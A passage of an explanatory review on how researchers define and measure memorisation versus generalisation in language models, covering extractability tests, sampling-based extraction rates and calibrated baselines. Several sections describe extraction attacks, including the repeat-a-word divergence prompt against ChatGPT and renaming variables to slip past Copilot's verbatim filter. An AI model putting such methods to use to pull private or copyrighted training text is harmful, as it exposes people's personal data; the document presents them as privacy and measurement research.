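# Counterfactual memorisation and other definitions that separate memorisation from generalisation in language models

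## What it means to say that a model has memorised a text

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Some of these models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Researchers call the storage that makes this possible memorisation, and they contrast it with generalisation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes generalisation as extracting regularities from the training data and applying them to data the system has not seen.

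The distinction between memorisation and generalisation matters for copyright and for privacy, since training text can contain phone numbers and home addresses. It also matters to anyone who studies the inside of a network and wants to know whether part of it stores a rule or a copy of the training text. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveyed the literature and found no universally accepted definition of memorisation.

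### From the next token to a whole text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Once "all" is added to the sequence, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The two-token continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

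The same multiplication works at any length. In memorisation research the opening that goes into the model is the prefix, and the continuation under test is the suffix. For a suffix of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ:

p(suffix | prefix) = p(s₁ | prefix) × p(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | prefix, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Products like this shrink quickly as the suffix gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.6. At 0.9 per token, the probability is about 0.005. Researchers therefore usually work with logarithms. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a low loss means a high probability. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a token with probability one half has a loss of one bit, and "all" in the example has a loss of about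 1.2 bits.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on the training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the optimal solution to this objective, taken literally, is to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set. Learning spelling, grammar and arithmetic also lowers the loss, and does so on many texts at once. The loss alone does not show how much of the improvement comes from memorisation and how much from these general skills.

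There are two basic ways to generate text from a trained model. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prefix always yields the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. The choice affects what counts as reproducing a text. If the model gives each token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time, while plain sampling produces it about once in 200 attempts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that under greedy decoding, a continuation's generation probability can only be 1 or 0. A suffix with one token that narrowly missed being the most probable therefore gets a 0, as gibberish does.

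### Members, non-members and near-duplicates

A text is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. To test generalisation, developers usually hold some texts back from training and measure the model's loss on these non-members. Jurafsky and Martin warn that if a test sentence is in the training data, the model will give it an artificially high probability.

Holding a text back from training does not ensure that the model never sees it, because the same text can appear elsewhere on the web. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched several standard datasets for repeated text. In C4, a large public collection of web pages, they found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in the training portion and 61 times in the portion set aside for testing. They also counted near-duplicates, texts that differ only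 in small details, such as two flight adverts that were identical apart from the places, the dates and the number of flights a week. By their measure, near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the examples in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

A model may do well on an advert held back from training because it stored a near-identical one that was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues therefore define membership with a tolerance. They fix a length, a measure of how far two strings differ, and a largest permitted difference. A string is a member if the training data contain any string of that length within that difference of it. A non-member must have no close copy anywhere in the training data, which is a stronger condition than having been held back.

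A model can memorise only texts in its training data, but most of the argument is about which of those texts it has memorised. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* that being in the training data is not enough, because a model trains on trillions of tokens and does not necessarily keep a copy of a text it has seen once. A small gap between a model's average training and test losses does not rule out memorisation either. Carlini and colleagues collected 1,800 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2 that they suspected were memorised, and more than 600 were verbatim training text, even though the model's training loss was only about 10% below its test loss.

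### Two causes of high probability

The legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely describes a model as having memorised a sequence when its training leads it to assign that sequence an unusually high probability. The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusually high.

A model can assign high probability to a training text for two reasons. One is storage, meaning that its parameters hold information specific to that text. The other is predictability, meaning that the model learned enough from the other training texts to continue this one. Either can produce the same output with the same loss. Both can also contribute to a single passage, as when the model predicts the ordinary phrases from what it learned elsewhere but has stored a name or a date.

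Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, describe a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker each learn a German paragraph by heart and recite it perfectly. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from the grammar and meaning, but to the English speaker the paragraph is a string of letters. The English speaker therefore relied more on memorisation, although an examiner who heard only the recitations could not tell them apart.

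Ghosh and colleagues also tried to measure how often this confusion arises in practice. They took 10,000 strings that earlier work had listed as memorised because the model Pythia-1B-deduped could reproduce them from its training data. They gave the prefixes of these strings to OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different dataset. OLMo-1B reproduced 52% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia on 39% of them. Many of the examples they print are easy to continue, such as consecutive dates, numbered variables in computer code, or a single repeated phrase.

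They conclude that such strings are predictable and not specifically memorised. That seems right for the dates and the numbered variables. But their examples also include a passage from the Acts of the Apostles and a standard software licence, which are so common online that both training sets very probably contain them, so OLMo-1B may have memorised them too. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about its own comparison model, whose high scores could come from near-identical code in its training data or from boilerplate that any competent model would predict. Ghosh and colleagues allow for this by treating the second model's accuracy as an upper bound on what can be predicted from context alone. The 39% is also best read as an upper bound.

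Both studies needed a predictability baseline, which is how well a model would do on a text without having stored it. Cooper and colleagues hold that a claim of memorisation is valid only relative to such a baseline. Even a definition that mentions no baseline relies on one. Researchers commonly give a model a 50-token prefix and count the text as memorised if the model produces the next 50 tokens exactly. This assumes that a model that had not stored the text would almost never get 50 tokens right in a row. The assumption is reasonable for a paragraph of a novel but plainly false for a list of consecutive dates.

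Some outputs are hard to classify as either memorisation or generalisation. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with a street address in San Francisco and got back 94107, a correct zip code for the city. No general rule yields that number, so the model must have stored it, but it may have learned it from thousands of pages rather than memorised any one text. Carlini and colleagues accept that this is memorisation in an abstract sense, and they distinguish such cases by counting the training documents that contain the string.

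### Six test cases

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides the text that a model can reproduce into recited (highly duplicated), reconstructed (predictable from a template) and recollected (seen rarely). The six cases below cover these three kinds and add some that are harder for a definition to handle.

1. Counting from 1 to 1000. A chat model will do this on a five-word instruction. Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose interest is in creative works and copyright, leave such outputs in a "gray area". Ghosh and colleagues object that the model can produce the string by simple reasoning, and that filing it under memorisation risks a plain misclassification. The string may well be a member, since somebody has surely put a list of the integers online.

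2. A famous quotation found in thousands of documents. Cooper and colleagues use a line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky: "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Knowledge of English does not supply this exact wording. On the other hand, no single document is responsible for the model's having it.

3. A web page made from a template in which only a name changes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found a close relative in Wikipedia, where article after article states that some place is an unincorporated community in some county of Virginia. The frame occurs many times in the training data, and a particular name may occur in it only once.

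4. A random number planted once. Researchers insert such a string, known as a canary, into the training data on purpose. Here the baseline is a matter of arithmetic. If the number has nine random digits, a model that has not stored it can do no better on average than one chance in a billion, or about 30 bits. No other text can help.

5. A news report of a single event. Zhang and colleagues print one from RealNews about a Texas school that lifted an honours student's suspension. The names and the quotations belong to that event, while much of the phrasing belongs to news writing in general. The same article often appears on more than one site, so the test case has to stipulate a report with no near-duplicates.

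6. A fluent sentence that was never in the training data. Cooper and colleagues took a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the developers of the model Llama 2 13B had finished collecting its training text. By searching for a specially optimised prompt shorter than the statement, they got the model to output it. The model cannot have memorised the sentence, so a test that this sentence passes does not by itself detect memorisation.

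We know where the information could have come from in only two cases, the Brunson sentence and the canary. In the other four, reasonable people can disagree about what result a definition should give, usually because they want the definition for different purposes. For example, someone worried about leaked secrets has little reason to care about the integers, while a copyright lawyer may care a good deal about the quotation, no matter how many pages repeat it.

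### Three questions to put to any definition

Extractability, exposure, counterfactual memorisation and the measures in bits treat these cases differently, and most of the differences come down to three choices.

The unit of memorisation can be a token, a string or a whole document, and the choice can affect both scores and counts. On the template page, a score averaged over the document mostly reflects the frame, and a score for the name alone may be quite different. Carlini and colleagues count the training documents that contain a string, with each web page as one document, so a phone number that appears ten times on one page counts once. Satvaty and colleagues describe a further option, where the unit is a link between entities. On this view, a model that connects a person with the right phone number has revealed it, even if the sentence it produces is new.

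As a baseline, researchers have used other texts that the model never saw, other models, and the same training run with the text taken out. For a canary, they can count the alternative sequences that could have been inserted. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compares the probability of a suffix after its prefix with the probability of the suffix on its own. These baselines control for different things. A second model trained on much the same web pages will have seen the Gretzky line too, so comparing the two models makes the line look predictable, even though it looks memorised when compared with new sentences of similar length and style.

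Definitions of memorisation differ in whether they describe one trained model or a training procedure. The probability of a suffix after a prefix is a property of one particular network, and anyone with access to that network's probabilities can compute it. The measure of Zhang and colleagues is an average over many networks, some trained with the text and some without, so it describes what a training procedure tends to do with a text in a given dataset. Two networks from the same procedure can store different texts, because each starts from different random parameters and may see a different selection of the data. If a researcher is looking for a memorised text inside one network, a high average across other networks makes it likely that the text is stored there but does not establish it.

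## Extractability: whether the model can be made to reproduce the text

A text is extractable if someone can prompt the model to output it. Developers routinely report extraction rates when they release a model, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) observe in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. But definitions of extraction differ in which prompts they allow and how many attempts they count.

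### Any prefix that works

In their study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues call a string s of N tokens extractable from a model if there is some prefix c after which s is the most probable continuation of that length:

s = arg max p(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ of N tokens

Nobody can compute this exactly for a long string, because there are too many candidates. Researchers instead generate text from the model, usually by greedy decoding, and check whether the output contains s.

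This first definition does not mention the training data. Carlini and colleagues bring them in with a second one, named after eidetic (photographic) memory. A string is k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most k examples in the training set X:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

The spelling of a common word has a very large k, and memorising it is harmless. A phone number that appears on a single web page has k = 1. Memorisation is more likely to be harmful when k is small, though Carlini and colleagues mention an exception, the secret name of a coming product, which a company may use in many internal documents. Researchers still use the condition on k. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), for example, tests GPT-Neo 1.3B on 100-token sequences that each occur only once in its training data.

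A low k rules out heavy repetition as the reason the model can reproduce a string, but the string may still be easy to predict. Suppose only one page in the training data lists the integers from 48,211 to 48,260. Any model that can count will continue the list, so the list qualifies as 1-eidetic, the strongest grade. Read literally, the formula also admits strings that occur in no training example, such as the Brunson sentence, although Carlini and colleagues clearly mean that the string must occur in at least one.

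### The text's own prefix

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) fixes the prompt in advance. It defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token string p comes directly before s in the training data and the model produces s from p under greedy decoding. (This k is the prompt length and is unrelated to the k above.) If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the tester prompts the model with "My phone number is" and checks whether it produces "555-6789".

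Researchers now call this discoverable extraction. The usual test uses a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, though some studies use 32 tokens for each. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in the data that Carlini and colleagues used. The test requires access to the training data but only one generation per text.

The extractability test also misses some copying. Among sequences that occurred 100 times in the training data, the model's output matched the true suffix in 15.8% of cases, but 32.6% of the outputs appeared somewhere in the training data. About half of the outputs found in the training data therefore reproduced a different text from the one the tester was looking for.

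### An adversary without the training data

An outsider trying to extract secrets does not have the true prefixes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore call a training example extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023).

In their own attack, they prompted models with random five-token blocks from Wikipedia and searched the output for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurred verbatim in the training data. They chose 50 because they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, between the training data and news articles written after the data were collected, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

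Nasr and colleagues compared the two definitions using 16,647 sequences and GPT-Neo 6B. When prompted with the true prefix, the model reproduced 5,010 of the sequences. The attack recovered 1,799 of these, a little over a third, and another 618 that prompting with the true prefix had missed. Discoverable extraction is therefore not a strict upper bound on what an attacker can extract. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused the 618 misses.

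A negative result under the adversary-based definition shows only that nobody has yet found a prompt that extracts the text. When Nasr and colleagues tested the model then behind ChatGPT, it emitted almost no training text in response to ordinary requests. But when they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, emitting training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

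### Near-verbatim matches

All the definitions so far require an exact match, so a copy that differs by a single comma doesn't count. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that stops a model from completing any short sequence of tokens found in its training data. The filtered models still produced close copies, with misspellings, altered spacing or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar filter, which blocked a well-known square-root routine. When Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the routine with French names.

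Ippolito and colleagues count a suffix as memorised if the model's output scores above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. In the worst case this doubled the amount of memorisation found. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and warn that it can both overcount and undercount. It could overcount on the template page, where a model that reproduces the long frame but gets the name wrong could still score above 0.75, even though only the name is specific to that page.

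### Counting attempts

Users of a deployed model usually get sampled output and can send the same prompt many times. Hayes and colleagues therefore call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model, given the true prefix, has probability at least p of outputting the true suffix at least once in n independent attempts.

Let q be the probability that a single attempt yields the suffix. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

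1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the text is extractable if this is at least p. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Because q is the product of the token probabilities, one pass of the text through the model is enough to compute it, without making the n attempts. A looser version of the definition accepts any output within a distance ε of the suffix. This version requires more computation because a great many strings may lie within that distance.

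Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding diverged there and did not return to the text. By the standard test, this text is not extractable. But when the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

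The table shows the chance of at least one success for this suffix and for two less probable ones.

| Probability per attempt (q) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 16.2% | 82.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

With p set at 0.5, the first suffix is extractable after 4 attempts, the second after 139 and the third after about 6.9 million. The second is roughly the one from the previous section that greedy decoding produces every time, so the greedy test can also overstate how likely a user is to see a suffix.

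Hayes and colleagues found both kinds of error when they tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy rate was 1.3%, while sampling could reach a rate of up to 9.04%. But with p at 0.999, sampling needed more than 169 attempts to approach the greedy rate. The choice of test also changed the ranking of models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate under sampling at every n.

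The ceiling of 9.04% exists because this sampler never draws a token from outside the top 40. A sampler that uses the whole vocabulary gives every string some positive probability, so unless n is limited, every string is extractable, including gibberish. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a suffix with q = 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They would reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that has a higher q than the model gives to comparable unseen text and that the model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

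The formula also works for models that do not generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a text with some tokens masked and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, call a text extractable under a given mask if there is a probability of at least p that one or more of n attempts restores every masked token exactly. Because the order varies between attempts, they estimate q by averaging over several runs.

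### Model size, repetition and prompt length

The best-known findings about what makes text extractable come from the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues. They tested GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters on about 500,000 training sequences, chosen to over-represent heavily repeated text. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extracted share by 19 percentage points. Sequences that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract. Longer prompts also increased extraction. The largest model completed 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

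Carlini and colleagues ran a control to test whether larger models reproduce more text only because they are better at guessing. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. They concluded that larger models memorise more.

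*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, a later paper that compares a suffix's probability with and without its prefix, also finds that the number of memorised sequences grows with model size. However, the share of extractable sequences that count as memorised by this metric generally falls, so some of the extra text that larger models reproduce seems to come from better prediction. The gap between extractability and memorisation is largest for short suffixes. When the suffix was a four-token name, up to 90% of extractable cases did not count as memorised.

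The size trend also holds only within a model family. Carlini and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on an overlapping but deduplicated dataset, memorised a smaller fraction of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo model did.

The effect of repetition on memorisation is less regular than the first results suggested. In T5, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text, sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times were memorised more often than those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The less frequent group was mainly whitespace, which is easy to predict. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares left-to-right training with training that also teaches the model to fill in missing middles. With left-to-right training, each further repetition increased extraction by less. With fill-in-the-middle training, extraction stayed low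 at small counts, rose more steadily, and was higher than with left-to-right training at the highest count.

Carlini and colleagues interpret the effect of prompt length as a sign that some memorised text can be extracted only when the prompt is specific enough. But a longer prompt also gives the model more context, which may help it predict the text without having memorised it. The extraction rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

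### Text in front of the prefix

In deployed systems, a prefix usually comes with other text, such as instructions or retrieved documents. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured how such text affects extraction, using 50,000 passages of web text and three instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters. They tested each prefix alone, then after the most relevant document in a collection of 67,655, then after the least relevant one. They counted a 32-token suffix as extractable if the natural logarithm of its probability was above −16. That threshold corresponds to a q of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or an even chance of producing the suffix at least once in roughly six million attempts.

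Most of the extractable passages were extractable in all three conditions, and Satvaty and colleagues call these the context-robust core. The rest form a context-sensitive boundary. Whether they were extractable depended on the context, and nearly all of them were close to the threshold. Added context suppressed extraction more often than it enabled it. The core was larger with longer prefixes. For Llama 3 8B with 32-token prefixes, 116 passages were extractable without context and 95 with the relevant document, and 72% of the passages extractable in either condition were extractable in both. With 128-token prefixes, the counts were 659 and 672, and the overlap was 91%.

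The core is robust only to the kinds of context that Satvaty and colleagues tried. When they put the prefix inside a chat format, so that the model had to reply to it instead of continuing it, measured extraction fell sharply in all three models.

One of the boundary passages is the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Given the prefix alone, Llama 3 had about one chance in 1.7 billion of producing the next lines, which is below the threshold. The chance rose to about one in 6,700 when the prefix followed retrieved text that included a forum question about a word for people who love silence. General knowledge of English is not enough to produce Keats's lines, so the network very probably contained them in both cases, and the added text made them easier to extract.

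### "Repeat after me" and counting

A model that follows instructions will repeat almost any sentence on request, so almost any string is extractable under the first definition in this section. Carlini and colleagues noticed this in their GPT-2 study. They saw that banning one such prompt would not help, since a user could ask for the sentence in lower case instead, so they used only short prefixes. The definition of Nasr and colleagues has the same gap, because someone can copy a paragraph from a website and ask the model to repeat it without having seen the training data. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct "repeat after me" prompts with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, and it repeated both at the same rate.

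Using the text's own prefix removes most, but not all, of this problem. Satvaty and colleagues give the example of a message about a computer game that contains the same passage twice. The 64-token prefix already includes the entire 32-token suffix, so the model can copy the answer from its prompt.

Counting is a harder case because the prompt does not contain the answer. In another of their examples, a web page lists error messages about line 600 and then line 602 of a program, and the suffix is the same message about line 604. A small OLMo 2 model gave this suffix a probability of about one in 440, far above the threshold. The page is in the training data, the prefix is genuine and the match is exact, but a model not trained on the page could continue it by following the pattern.

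Researchers remove such cases in various ways. The GPT-2 study compared each output's likelihood under GPT-2 with its likelihood under a second model, or with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Nasr and colleagues discard repetitive output and lists of numbers. Each method adds some estimate of predictability, which is not part of the definition of extraction.

On their own, these definitions cannot distinguish storage from predictability, because they measure only whether the model produces the text or how probable the text is, and storage and predictability both raise q. For ordinary prose, a researcher has to find out how high q would be for a similar text that the model never saw.

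## Judging extraction against text the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues obtain a baseline through what they call a matched comparison. They score passages from the training data alongside similar passages that the model cannot have seen, which serve as controls. They claim memorisation only where a training passage scores higher than unseen passages normally do. The method does not require retraining the model, but the researcher needs access to the model's probabilities and suitable unseen text.

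### From control scores to a threshold

Suppose a researcher has N controls and one candidate, the passage under test. Each passage has a score, such as the probability of its suffix after its own prefix. The researcher counts the controls that score at least as high as the candidate and computes

p̂ = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

This is a conformal p-value, which measures how a new item ranks among known ones. The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself, so p̂ is the fraction of all N + 1 scores that are at least as high as the candidate's. A small p̂ means that almost no unseen passage scores that high.

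The researcher also chooses α, the acceptable false-positive rate, which is how often a non-member may pass as memorised. The rule is to claim memorisation when p̂ ≤ α. Multiplying both sides by N + 1 gives

1 + number of controls scoring at least as high ≤ α(N + 1)

The left side is a whole number, so rounding the right side down to a whole number K doesn't change the condition. The condition then holds exactly when fewer than K controls score at least as high as the candidate, which means the candidate scores strictly above the K-th highest control. That control's score is the threshold.

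If the three highest scores among 19 controls are 0.03, 0.004 and 0.0009, and α is 10%, then α(N + 1) is 2, so K is 2 and the threshold is 0.004. A candidate that scores 0.01 has one control above it, so p̂ = 2/20 = 0.10 and the researcher claims memorisation. A candidate that scores 0.002 has two controls above it, so p̂ = 3/20 = 0.15 and the researcher makes no claim. With 19 controls, α cannot usefully go below 5%, because even a candidate that scores higher than every control has p̂ = 1/20. With 5,000 controls, the limit is about 0.02%.

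The rule works because a non-member candidate chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Such a candidate leads to a false claim only if it comes first or second, which has probability 2/20. In general, the probability is K/(N + 1), which is never more than α. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make false claims rarer.

### What the guarantee requires

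The argument holds only if the controls were not in the training data and were selected by the same rule as the candidates, with the same source, format and length. The researcher must also fix the model, prompts, scoring method and α before looking at any scores.

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the rate of false claims exceeds α. If some controls were in the training data, they may score high and raise the threshold, so the researcher misses some memorised passages but makes no extra false claims.

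Even with perfect controls, the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and α at 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for 95% of control sets, the actual false-positive rate at that threshold lies between 0.032% and 0.205%. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so limiting the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 candidates to 0.1% would take about five million controls. A candidate that scores below the threshold may still be memorised in a way this prompt does not reveal.

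Averaging also limits what the test can establish about an individual text. Suppose the candidates and controls are ordinary encyclopaedia passages, except for one candidate that is a list of consecutive integers. The model continues the list with near certainty, and hardly any control is as predictable, so the list clears the threshold even if the model never stored it. This does not violate the guarantee, because such lists are rare among non-members too.

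Cooper and colleagues would compare repetitive text with repetitive controls. In an informal trial, Llama 3.1 70B gave high probability to loops of both "I love you" and the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope". Such controls would raise the threshold, and the list of integers would no longer pass. But the researcher has to notice that a text is of a special kind before choosing suitable controls.

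### Wikipedia passages

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They used a 50-token prefix for every passage and tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the members' 10-token suffixes. The same procedure flagged 1.84% of non-members, which is the false-positive floor. Predictability alone could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions, although the test does not identify which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the members' suffixes, against a floor of 0.04%. That floor came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

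Sampling probabilities give more detail. With α at 0.1%, a 10-token suffix counted as memorised only if the model's probability of producing it was above 0.95. For a 50-token suffix, the threshold was 0.0000089. Cooper and colleagues define the calibrated memorisation rate as the share of members above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. This rate was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes, so the longer suffixes gave more evidence of memorisation even though the model reproduced them far less often.

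An exhaustive check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls were contaminated with text from before the cutoff. At the strictest possible α, the threshold is the highest control score, so one contaminated control can set it. Removing the 12 raised the calibrated rate at that α from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The test also gives evidence on whether larger models memorise more or only predict better, because each model has its own threshold. For 50-token suffixes at a target of 0.1%, the calibrated rates for OLMo 2 were 2.74% with 7 billion parameters, 3.68% with 13 billion and 3.70% with 32 billion. At a target of 10%, they were 15.78%, 19.82% and 23.22%. Memorisation still seems to grow with size after this correction, but the two larger models have almost the same rate at the 0.1% target.

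### Whole books

A false-positive rate describes a population of texts, but someone asking about one novel has no population to sample. Cooper and colleagues instead score every passage of a book in the training data and compare the scores with those from a newer book by the same author. They pair Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, with *The Secret of Secrets*, which came out in 2025, after the developers of Llama 3.1 had finished collecting its training data.

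The procedure slides a window along each book, with 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. The researchers remove passages in the newer book that quote older sources, then set the threshold at the book's highest remaining score, rounded up to a power of ten. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model has very probably memorised.

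| Book in the training data | Threshold for Llama 3.1 70B | Share of the book above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

The last row shows that a book can be in the training data without this procedure detecting any memorisation of it. Only one window of *Killer Instinct* scored above its threshold.

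These thresholds are very small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has an average probability of about 0.38 per token (the geometric mean), which is high for prose. Cooper and colleagues also report how much of each book still exceeds the threshold when they raise it by five orders of magnitude. For *The Da Vinci Code* it is 55.6%. Over 50 tokens, that raises the average probability per token by only about 26%. A model that had read many summaries of the plot might gain some of that without having stored the text, and the newer book does not control for such knowledge. A single passage just above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. But plot summaries are unlikely to explain why most of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeds the original threshold, which is the probability of the most predictable passage in an entire unseen book.

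The census has no certified false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows are not independent draws because they share most of their text, and the maximum would change with a different control book.

Most of this memorised text would never appear in practice. Within 100,000 queries, sampling has at least a 95% chance of producing passages that cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. This gap is the reason for the narrow sense of "extractable memorisation" that Cooper and colleagues propose. Stated in full, it has two parts. Given a fixed procedure, a budget of n queries and a tolerance δ, a text is extractably memorised if

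1. its score clears the threshold from a matched comparison, and
2. the procedure generates it within n queries with probability at least 1 − δ.

With n at 100,000 and δ at 5%, the second condition requires a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. Other decoding methods that use similar amounts of compute may also satisfy it. One search algorithm that uses about as much compute as 20 samples recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including some passages that sampling would probably miss in 100,000 attempts.

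The second condition matters to a publisher or to someone whose phone number is in the training data. The first is the relevant one for a researcher looking inside the network, because a model can hold information about a text that it would almost never output.

### Short prompts that produce long texts

The Brunson sentence from the six test cases comes from a check that Cooper and colleagues made on a different measure, the adversarial compression ratio of Schwarzschild and colleagues. To compute it, one searches for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a target text, and then divides:

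adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the target / tokens in the shortest prompt found

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. They reason that the model must supply whatever the prompt does not. The prompt need not make sense, and the search for one usually finds a jumble of word fragments.

The definition contains no baseline, but Schwarzschild and colleagues did test the measure on text the models had not seen. They tried random token strings and sentences from news articles published after the training data were collected, and the search never found a prompt shorter than the target. However, they ran these controls only on Pythia models, while their main results concerned famous quotations and other models.

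Cooper and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 13B. For the 17-token Gretzky line, they found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. For the 23-token Brunson sentence, they found a 22-token prompt, a ratio of 1.05. The Brunson sentence therefore counts as memorised under this criterion, even though it was first spoken after the model's training ended.

The Brunson result needs qualifying because it used a different test from the original definition, which requires greedy decoding to produce the target exactly. In 11 of 16 runs, prompts that the released code marked as successful did not produce the target exactly. Cooper and colleagues therefore accepted a prompt if the target's tokens had an average probability of at least 0.9 after it. For a 23-token sentence, that can mean about a 9% chance of producing the whole sentence. The Brunson prompt also contained several words from the sentence,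 such as "worst" and "scenario", and passed the length test by one token. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlap, which could lower the ratio for the Brunson sentence below 1.

One success with a prompt a single token shorter than its target does not show how often the measure goes wrong, but there is a general reason to distrust ratios just above 1. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 15 bits of information, whereas a good model needs only a few bits to encode a token of ordinary English. A prompt of 22 arbitrary tokens can therefore carry more than enough information to specify a fluent sentence of 23. This is a less likely explanation for a ratio well above 1, but without matched controls nobody knows how high the ratio must be to indicate memorisation.

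### How probable the suffix is after other prefixes

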